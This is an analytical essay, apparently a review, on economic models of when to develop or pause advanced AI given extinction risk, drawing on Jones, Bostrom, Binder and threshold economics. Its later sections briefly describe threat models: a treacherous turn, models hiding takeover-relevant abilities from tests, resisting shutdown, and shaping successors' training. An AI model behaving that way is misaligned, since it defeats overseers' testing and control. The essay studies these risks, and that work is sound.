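These very low risk tolerances come largely from the assumed value of life. Jones chooses the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's value of 6 and everything else unchanged, the highest acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's estimates show how a delayed or growing danger changes the decision, but they are weak evidence that AI has to be almost perfectly safe.

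Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at γ = 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. People would still be rich, because consumption growing at 30% a year would make up for the loss in about eight years.

### Made-up numbers

Jones says that the yearly risks in the first model are "completely made up". The second model partly avoids this problem because readers can compare its cutoffs with their own estimates. If we treat Amodei's 10% to 25% and Christiano's 50% as risks of extinction, both are too high to accept for 10% growth alone at γ = 2. If AI would also halve mortality, the cutoff rises to 29%, which is above Amodei's range but below Christiano's estimate.

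The benefits are as speculative as the risks. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast growth of 3.5% if AI becomes very capable. If AI raised growth from 2% to only that rate and did not improve health, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be about 2%. Jones also suspects that large benefits and large risks go together. If so, it would be a mistake to combine a high estimate of the benefits with a low estimate of the risks.

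*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. This objection matters less for the cutoffs, because a reader who doubts the harm can compare them with a lower estimate of the risk.

### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. For an individual, both mean a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which could justify lower cutoffs.

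Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason for the difference. People can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but this doesn't help if everyone dies. They also find that people who recognise the risk of extinction become more impatient, which gives them less incentive to prevent extinction.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the paper leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy. This is only partly fair, because Jones's total includes future people, though discounting makes those in the distant future matter very little. The planner also cares only about how long people live and how much they consume. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that looking at consumption, utility or survival alone leaves out much of what would make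 life good after such a transition. In Jones's models, a world in which people were rich but had permanently lost control of their future, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, would count as a complete success.

### Safety research

The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* can't make the AI safer before using it. Jones concedes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, after which calculations like these would apply. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowered a yearly risk of 1% by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause was worthwhile only when γ was close to 1 and either the pause brought the larger reduction or the planner discounted the future less. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but added a correction in August 2025 because the code had missed some better options. The new code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table left out.

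Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research directly. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and researching safety, and what it learns about safety makes every later model less dangerous. Gan starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of losing control of AI.

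In one of Gan's policies, the laboratory does only safety research at first, then follows its original development plan about a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then the plan needs an eighth of that power instead of half, and much of the rest can still go to safety research. The risk falls to 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

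If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, this trade-off is very favourable. But Gan's estimates of the risk and of how well safety research works come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the danger. The 8% figure assumes that research is less productive than in Gan's central estimate. If it were even less productive, the policy would need a longer delay to keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit.

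### The missing planner

No single planner decides how AI develops. In the October 2025 slides, Jones remarks that AI laboratories "do not internalize the risks to all of us", meaning that their decisions leave out the potential harm to others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about investors, who each treat the shared risk as fixed, while a planner would recognise that more AI capacity increases it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that rivals may deploy AI when a planner would still hold back.

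Jones's results are therefore better suited to judging what companies do than to predicting it, and they also give governments a target. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. This would discourage companies from running AI and help make it safer, but governments would have to set the tax rate without knowing how large the risk is.

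## Whether to wait for safer systems

A planner who would reject a powerful AI system today might accept one in ten years if researchers used the time to lower the existential risk and find out how large it is. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that the system might have cured, everyone would go without its other benefits, and humanity would remain exposed to dangers such as nuclear war, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent.

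### Binder's rule

The simplest version of this trade-off is a 2021 model by Binder. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites it as a forerunner. In the model, a planner cares only about whether humanity survives and goes on to a good future. Each year, humanity faces a background risk, λ, of extinction from causes other than AI. The planner can build a superintelligence at any time t, with probability p(t) that it is aligned. If it is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if not, everyone dies.

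If S(t) is the chance that humanity lasts until time t, the overall chance of success is S(t) × p(t). Waiting raises p but lowers S, and it is worthwhile as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > λ

So the planner should wait while the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual background risk, and launch when the two are equal. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the planner should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the planner should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 9%.

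A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it has reason to launch advanced AI sooner. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 12% to 8% could lead that government to go ahead when humanity would do better to wait.

Binder's rule does not support waiting forever, because if the background risk never falls towards zero, something will eventually destroy humanity, and even a poor gamble is better than that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. It also warns that AI risk might rise during a delay, because of war or because better hardware accumulates and makes later progress more abrupt.

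### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work. He argues that, on this view, building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone alive today will eventually die too.

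The first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. With a risk x that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

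which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that describing him as calling a 97% risk acceptable would risk being "highly misleading", because the model behind that figure measures only life expectancy. The model ignores who would get the extra years and how much people would value them, and it does not include the option of waiting.

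### Waiting for safety research

The next model lets the planner choose a launch date. Until then, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year (one in 40), and after a successful launch they die at a rate m₁ of 0.07%. The AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if this is negative, the planner launches at once. The formula is very close to Binder's rule, with people's ordinary death rate in place of the risk of extinction.

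The table gives some of Bostrom's results, in years. Safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The figure of 31.4 corrects a misprint that a reader found in the original.

| Safety progress | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% a year | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% a year | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
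| 50% a year | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. In the 50% column, progress of 1% a year would raise the chance of success from 50% to 50.5% in the first year, a relative gain of 1%, while 2.5% of people would die waiting. Progress of 10% a year would raise it to 55%, which outweighs those deaths, and the planner waits 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19%. With progress of 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% in one year and 1% in 20 months, after which further delay could reduce it only slightly.

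### How much people value later years

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one today. Bostrom next discounts later years at 3% a year, then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally assumes that each additional year matters less to people who already expect many. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and waiting times are again in years.

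| Assumption | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 0.7 | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Later years count for less | 2.6 | 29.1 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Life is twice as good after success | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Additional years matter less | 1.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Discounting makes a large difference because it shrinks the potential gain. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years count as only about 33, and an expected 40 years as 18. I calculate that, in the simple choice between now and never, this alone lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%.

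The last row uses a risk aversion of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies in health economics. This value is fairly mild, and it applies to years of life, whereas the γ in Jones's models applies to consumption. Someone with this value would stake their whole remaining life on a coin toss if winning multiplied its discounted value by a little over 2.5. Bostrom notes that few people would accept such a toss to double their remaining lifespan. Many would probably refuse the larger payoff too, and they would want to wait longer than the last row suggests. Even with this adjustment, the planner facing a 50% risk and 10% progress launches when the risk is still 21%.

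### Fast development, then a pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once developers have built one, researchers can examine it, test it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this stage, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

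In one scenario, developers already have such a system. Research reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to about 35% after the first stage and 26% after the second. The planner would then launch, after a pause of nearly 16 months, because progress of 5% a year is too slow to justify waiting longer. The pause would last three and a half months if the risk started at 5%, and a little over six years if it started at 80%.

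The windfall is also a reason to develop the system quickly before pausing, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and research removes only 5% of the risk each year until the system arrives. A planner who could have the system immediately would take it, pause for the same 16 months and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule.

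The case for hurrying depends heavily on the research speeds assumed in these scenarios. If progress stayed at 5% a year, under Bostrom's formulas the planner would wait more than five years anyway, so there would be no reason to develop the system sooner.

Researchers also have to be able to study the system safely. Its developer would be running it internally during the pause, and a misaligned system past the danger threshold might cause harm before a public launch. In that case, the most dangerous moment would come at the start of the pause, before the windfall had reduced the risk.

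### What tests are worth

Waiting can also give people better information about the risk. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is when it first becomes available. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals the risk at that moment.

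By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Updating on the test result with Bayes' rule gives a risk of about 24% if the system passes and 64% if it fails. The planner can launch soon after a series of passes or keep working after failures, which is better than choosing a date in advance.

Testing delays the launch in some scenarios and brings it forward in others. When the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where the planner would otherwise wait 6.3 years, testing shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off on average. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

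These tests would be much less useful against the treacherous turn that Bostrom described in 2014. If safe and dangerous systems passed equally often, the planner would learn nothing from a pass but might still launch early because of it.

### If people were dying less

Waiting would do less harm if ordinary medicine, or AI built only for medical research, could greatly extend lives. In the scenario where the system is already available and the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom finds that cutting the death rate to 0.07% before the launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is almost 15 years. New weapons or a war could shorten the best pause by making the wait more deadly.

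A reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, even though it could greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause as late as possible.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has good reason to want more safety research first, while the old and the sick have the most to lose from a delay. People with hard lives have less to lose if the launch fails. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

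### Future people and present wishes

Counting future generations changes the result more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's simplest formula gives a wait of eight months and a launch at 19% risk. Binder's rule, which counts future generations, gives a wait of about 29 years and a launch at 1% risk, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about half of the people alive today would die during those 29 years.

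One commenter calculated a compromise in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to justify a much longer wait.

Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, finds this evasive. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other analysis for a future that might never come. Bostrom writes that the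 models do not support any particular policy on their own, but a reader could easily remember the slogan without the restriction.

Jan Kulveit objected that the models also leave out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and, for some, a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted that concern for children favours waiting, but pointed out that people also have ageing parents. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world to last belongs in the analysis of existential risk that the paper postponed.

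Another commenter defended the paper's focus, arguing that birth rates are falling, that politics is mostly about people who are already alive, and that participants in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when the question was put most plainly. This is fair evidence that most people give distant generations little weight, but in the example above even a small weight changed the launch date by a decade.

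### Who would get the extra years

Bostrom conceded that the figure of 1,400 years was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". The figure matters less once later years are discounted, since at 3% a year even an infinite life would count for only about 33 years. Whether everyone gets the treatment matters much more. If only one person in ten got it and everyone else's lifespan stayed the same, I calculate that the cutoff for launching now rather than never would fall from 44% to about 7%, assuming the same discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life.

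Readers suggested several reasons why life extension might not reach everyone, such as its price or a decision by powerful people to keep it for themselves. One reader feared that superintelligence aligned only with its owners could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models compare long life, ordinary life and death, so they do not include outcomes worse than death.

The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the analysis could inform whoever makes the decision, and that the process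 will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate" in any case. Bostrom's reply is a reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

### Pausing when the system is most valuable

Bostrom's plan requires a developer to stop when it has the most valuable system ever built. A 16-month pause would probably outlast the few months in which developers now recover much of a model's cost. The developer would also face humanitarian pressure to launch. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 80 million people would die during the pause, and their families would know that a possible cure already existed.

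Bostrom nevertheless thinks a late pause may be easier to influence than the speed of development, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. Company leaders and policymakers might think more carefully about the final decision, and a delay of a few months then could reduce the risk more than the same delay earlier.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that any lead is currently no more than a few months, so a pause of 16 months would require competitors or governments to cooperate. For example, the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

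Bostrom lists many ways in which such efforts could backfire:

- A pause that comes too early, or a warning that no disaster follows, could make people less willing to listen later.
- Badly designed rules could produce paperwork instead of safety.
- Work could move to less careful countries, secret projects or the military.
- Countries could cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
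- Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended.
- A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and campaigns for a pause could provoke extremism or a backlash from the industry.
- The powers needed to enforce a pause could lead to totalitarian rule, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is. A critic replied that several of them involve a pause that fails to stop development, which is a reason to design a better pause. The critic also noted that military interest and international rivalry are growing even though there is no pause. Some of the dangers also apply to Bostrom's own plan. Inspectors and agreements take years to arrange, so developing the system as fast as possible would leave less time to prepare for the pause that is supposed to make the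 system safe.

### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but might turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries that had adopted it would be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. In the model, the best policy is therefore to limit use at first and usually to speed up adoption later.

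Waiting can be valuable when harm is irreversible. In an invented example, a technology would bring an industry $10 billion a year for ten years but has a 10% chance of causing $300 billion of irreversible harm. Adopting it now is worth $100 billion minus an expected loss of $30 billion, or $70 billion. If the industry waits a year and learns for certain whether the technology is harmful, it has a 90% chance of collecting $90 billion over the remaining nine years and otherwise avoids the harm, so waiting is worth $81 billion. Waiting is better even though immediate adoption would also pay. If the industry could reverse the harm cheaply, it would do better to adopt at once and stop if something went wrong.

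Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is the case when the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to productivity, because faster improvement then also makes the technology destructive sooner. A single tax on the technology would help slow companies that ignore external costs, but it generally would not produce the best result because industries differ. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

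Their argument assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024) considers what happens if they learn by using the technology instead. Slower adoption then means slower learning, and wider use can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can still reverse course. This argument is strong for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but much weaker for a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time it fails. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combines learning through development with irreversibility, on the grounds that people cannot unlearn how to build a bomb.

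*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. It recommends a cap on how much a company can expand or develop a technology in a given period, which regulators would adjust as they learned more. They would not need to know how the company learns or what it wants, because the cap guarantees the best worst-case result. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one regulators would have no reason to abandon later. But they would still need some estimate of the danger to decide how low to set the cap, because the guarantee covers only uncertainty about the company.

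## Advancing when the danger threshold is unknown

AI developers decide one model at a time whether to continue. Each decision to continue can look sensible by itself, even if the whole series is almost certain to end in disaster.

### The stepwise gamble

Suppose each new model multiplies the value of AI by k and has a chance p of killing everyone. Someone who cares only about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, should build the next model whenever

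(1 − p) × k > 1

On Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder, every rung pays five times as much as the one below (k = 5). This person would accept any risk below 80% per rung, so a risk of p = 10% is well within the limit. After ten rungs the payoff is almost ten million times as large, but the chance of having survived is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After fifty rungs it is about 0.5%. Because k and p are the same at every rung, the climber never reaches one where stopping is better.

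The economist Tyler Cowen once asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would keep playing a similar gamble, in which each round has a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of making it all disappear. Cowen (2024) reprints the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. According to *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, Bankman-Fried endorsed continuing to play. The expected number of Earths grows by 2% a round and reaches 1.22 after ten rounds, but the chance that any Earth remains is then 1 in 840. In March 2024 the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case described him as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth.

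In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

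Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning it implies that giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast is better. It may be timid, meaning it sometimes implies that no gain, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

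Unlike the devil's customer, who finds out only at the end whether the ticket works, AI developers find out after each step whether they have survived it. They can then stop and keep what they have gained. But a survivor who maximises expected value faces the same odds at every step, and so makes the same choice again.

### When extra value matters less

Climbers have a reason to stop if they care less about each further increase in wealth, as people do in Jones's models. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for one more rung if each rung multiplies everyone's consumption by five. It assumes, as those models do, that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start.

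| Rung | Value proportional to consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 21% | 12% |
| Second | 80% | 17% | 2.3% |
| Third | 80% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Fourth | 80% | 13% | 0.1% |

If each rung carries a 10% risk, a planner with γ = 2 climbs once and stops, because utility has a ceiling and the first rung takes people most of the way to it. With γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, and the planner climbs six times, accepting a total risk of 47%. It then stops because each rung adds the same amount of utility while the amount at stake keeps growing.

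One drawback of a ceiling is that someone close to it would refuse an enormous improvement to avoid a tiny risk. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that events in remote parts of the universe could change what people ought to do here, since those events affect how close the total value is to the ceiling. They find a ceiling especially hard to accept for bad things, because extra years of suffering don't seem to get less bad as they add up. A ceiling is easier to defend for consumption, since a second house adds less to most people's lives than the first.

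*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they have done for most of history. This means they don't have to keep advancing forever, but it doesn't help them decide at which step to stop.

### Never betting everything

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander draws a lesson from a gambler who starts with $1,000, guesses coin tosses correctly 75% of the time, and can bet any amount on each toss, double or nothing. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five tosses, but also a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. To make the money grow fastest in the long run, the gambler should bet half of it on each toss, according to a formula called the Kelly criterion.

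Alexander concludes that people should never bet everything, even on a great bet. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, a handful of people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and abundance. If they try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

The Kelly criterion, however, is a rule for gamblers who value every doubling of wealth equally, not a general rule of rationality. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* treats attitudes to risk as preferences like any others, and suggests that most people would be happiest betting only a fifth to a half of the Kelly amount. Someone who valued money in proportion to its amount should bet everything. But few people value the world that way, and everyone else would have to bear the consequences of such a bet.

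People can't follow Alexander's advice to the letter either, because, as he concedes, every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later. His argument is therefore best understood as a reason to set the acceptable risk far below what the average payoff would justify.

Advancing AI capability in small steps may not reduce risk the way dividing a bet into smaller ones can for a gambler. A smaller step is less likely to cross the danger threshold, but the loss is just as large if it does. Ten small steps carry the same total risk as one large step covering the same distance, unless people learn something along the way that makes them stop in time.

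### What a safe record implies

After a run of safe steps, the next step might be more or less dangerous than the first, depending on where the danger comes from.

Suppose every step carries the same risk but nobody knows how large it is. If people begin by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after n safe steps the chance that the next one fails is

1 / (n + 2)

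Suppose instead that a single threshold lies somewhere on a line of length L, and is equally likely to be at any point. Once people have safely reached x, the threshold must lie in the part that remains, so the hazard rate is

1 / (L − x)

The table gives the chance that the next step fails, with a line 100 steps long.

| Safe steps so far | Same unknown risk at every step | One threshold within 100 steps |
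|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 98 | 1% | 50% |

The middle column starts at 50% only because, under the uniform prior, a 99% risk is as likely as a 1% risk. With a more optimistic prior, it would start lower but still fall. The right-hand column rises because the threshold must lie somewhere on a line of finite length. If the threshold might lie at any distance, the hazard rate could stay constant or fall, depending on how likely people think the greater distances are.

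In a review of research on tipping points, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) explain that climate economists have drawn different policy conclusions from the same sort of record. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, assume that a temperature threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to some maximum. Under this assumption, every safe rise in temperature makes the next one more dangerous, so the best carbon tax grows faster than the economy. Allowing for tipping points lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

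Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski assume instead that the yearly risk is either zero or some fixed positive number. For example, if both are equally likely at first and the positive risk is 10%, ten safe years lower the chance that there is any danger from 50% to 26%, and twenty safe years lower it to 11%. The best tax can then grow more slowly than the economy, unless the underlying danger grows quickly.

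### Telling the two cases apart

A clean record is poor evidence about whether each step carries a constant risk or the danger begins at a threshold. The chance of fifty safe steps is 61% if each step carries a 1% risk, and 50% if the threshold is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps. The two cases differ more in what happens when developers repeat old steps. If the risk comes from something like human error, accidents should be about as common on repeated steps as on new ones, but if it comes from a threshold, trouble should follow new abilities and repeating old steps should be harmless.

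It also helps to know why current systems are safe. If they could cause a catastrophe but consistently didn't, their record would be good evidence that the risk per step is low. But METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, which fits the threshold case.

Developers could look for the threshold more directly by measuring the abilities that a takeover would require, such as working undetected or resisting shutdown. Steady growth in these abilities would suggest that the danger was getting closer, even if no harm had occurred. The test would fail if a model concealed them. Barnett and colleagues would also expect misaligned systems to fail visibly at intermediate levels, so people would not have to rely on the count of safe steps.

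### A threshold in the growth rule

In Jones's first model, the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life, v, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. Jones assumes a known hazard rate of 1% a year. We can replace this hazard rate with a danger threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 years of progress. Growth is still 10% a year, v starts at 6, and all the growth and risk arrive at once.

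After T years of progress the hazard rate is 1/(100 − T), so the planner stops when

v = 0.1 × (100 − T)

At γ = 1, v starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year, while the right-hand side starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 a year, so they meet at 8 after 20 years. The planner accepts a 20% risk of extinction for a sevenfold rise in consumption, compared with 33% for a 55-fold rise in Jones's version.

The same rule applies to a yearly risk that is constant but unknown. If small risks are more likely than large ones (an exponential prior) and the average is 1%, the hazard rate after T safe years is 1/(100 + T). The three cases then start with the same hazard rate and differ only in how it changes over time.

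| Source of the risk | Years, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant but unknown, 1% on average | No end | Approaches 100% | 5.0 | 5% |
| Constant and known, 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| One threshold within 100 years | 20 | 20% | 4.1 | 4% |

In the top row, the planner with γ = 1 never stops. Each safe year makes a year of life more valuable, but never by enough to offset how much less dangerous the next year looks. The planner continues because the risk might be extremely small, in which case consumption would become enormous. This is the same stepwise gamble, even though the planner updates its estimate of the risk correctly after every safe year.

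At γ = 2, the source of the risk hardly matters because extra consumption loses its appeal within about five years, before the hazard rate changes much. Fairly risk-averse people could therefore agree on when to stop without agreeing about thresholds, as long as they agreed on the initial hazard rate. If they thought the threshold lay within the next 60 years of progress, that rate would be at least 1.7%, and the planner would never start the AI at any of these values of γ.

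### Levels already reached

Resource economists have studied unknown thresholds since 1976, when Murray Kemp analysed how to eat a cake of unknown size. Others have applied the idea to the climate, groundwater that turns salty, and lakes that fill with algae.

The simplest of these models assume that crossing the threshold causes harm immediately, so if nothing has gone wrong at a given level, people can safely stay there indefinitely. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a resource whose reserves also rise and fall at random. While reserves are above their historic low, the user runs no immediate risk of crossing the threshold but learns nothing new about where it is.

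The planner should stop for good where the benefit of going slightly further equals the hazard rate multiplied by the damage. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) generalises an older result by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel that a planner already past that point should usually stay there. Going further is too dangerous, and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer.

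For AI, this favours a freeze over a withdrawal. Because people learn nothing about the threshold by waiting below it, they would need a separate reason to end the freeze, such as progress in alignment research that made crossing the threshold less dangerous.

However, a level that has been safe so far may not stay safe. Li and colleagues distinguish a fixed threshold from a stochastic one, which varies with outside conditions. A lake might absorb a certain amount of pollution in a normal year and collapse under the same amount in a hot one. An AI model could likewise become more dangerous if people supervised it less.

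Danger can also build up while the level of whatever causes it stays constant. Anne-Sophie Crépin and Eric Nævdal, whose work Li and colleagues describe, model the stress on a system separately from the pollution that causes it. In their model, stress keeps rising for some time after pollution stops increasing, and the system collapses if the stress gets too high. Gradual disempowerment might build up in the same way during a freeze.

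### When the harm comes late

Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner further from the shore and may crack some time before it breaks. In their model, the planner doesn't know when it has crossed the threshold. If nothing has happened yet, either the threshold is still ahead or the planner has already crossed it and the harm is on its way. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

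For example, suppose developers quickly advance 20 steps along a line of 100 and then stop, which leaves a 20% chance that they have crossed the threshold. Suppose also that, if they have crossed it, the harm takes five years on average to arrive, with the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that they crossed the threshold then falls to 8% after five years without harm and 3% after ten.

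When harm is delayed, then, people do learn by standing still, but they learn much less while moving fast. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories that lead to the same level today. Having survived so far is reassuring for someone who reached that level long ago and has barely moved since, but hardly at all for someone who reached it in a recent surge. AI companies are closer to the second history, since they replace their best models every few months. If the harm took a year or more to appear, the record of the latest models would be almost no evidence that the companies had not crossed the threshold.

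Harm from AI could be delayed if a misaligned system waited until it was more likely to succeed, as in a treacherous turn, or if it influenced the training of its successors.

Guillouet and Martimort find that surviving can be a reason for more caution, because it makes people more confident that the threshold is still ahead and so they still have something to protect. In their model, caution fades only when the planner is almost sure it has crossed the threshold, because further restraint would then achieve little.

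In Liski and Salanié's model, a large legacy can justify either more boldness or more caution, depending on how much people can reduce the damage by pulling back before it arrives. If pulling back would help little, a planner who suspects the catastrophe is already coming goes further, to enjoy the benefits while they last. In one simulation of a pandemic that might break the health system, a planner who put the economy first would stop at an infection level of 50 if sure no breakdown was coming, and at 110 if sure one was.

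If pulling back helps a lot, a larger legacy leads to more caution. In another simulation, a planner who put more weight on saving lives began at an infection level of 230 and imposed a complete lockdown. As time passed without a breakdown, the planner gradually relaxed the lockdown and let infections return to 230. The lockdown lasted longer when a breakdown was more likely to be already on its way.

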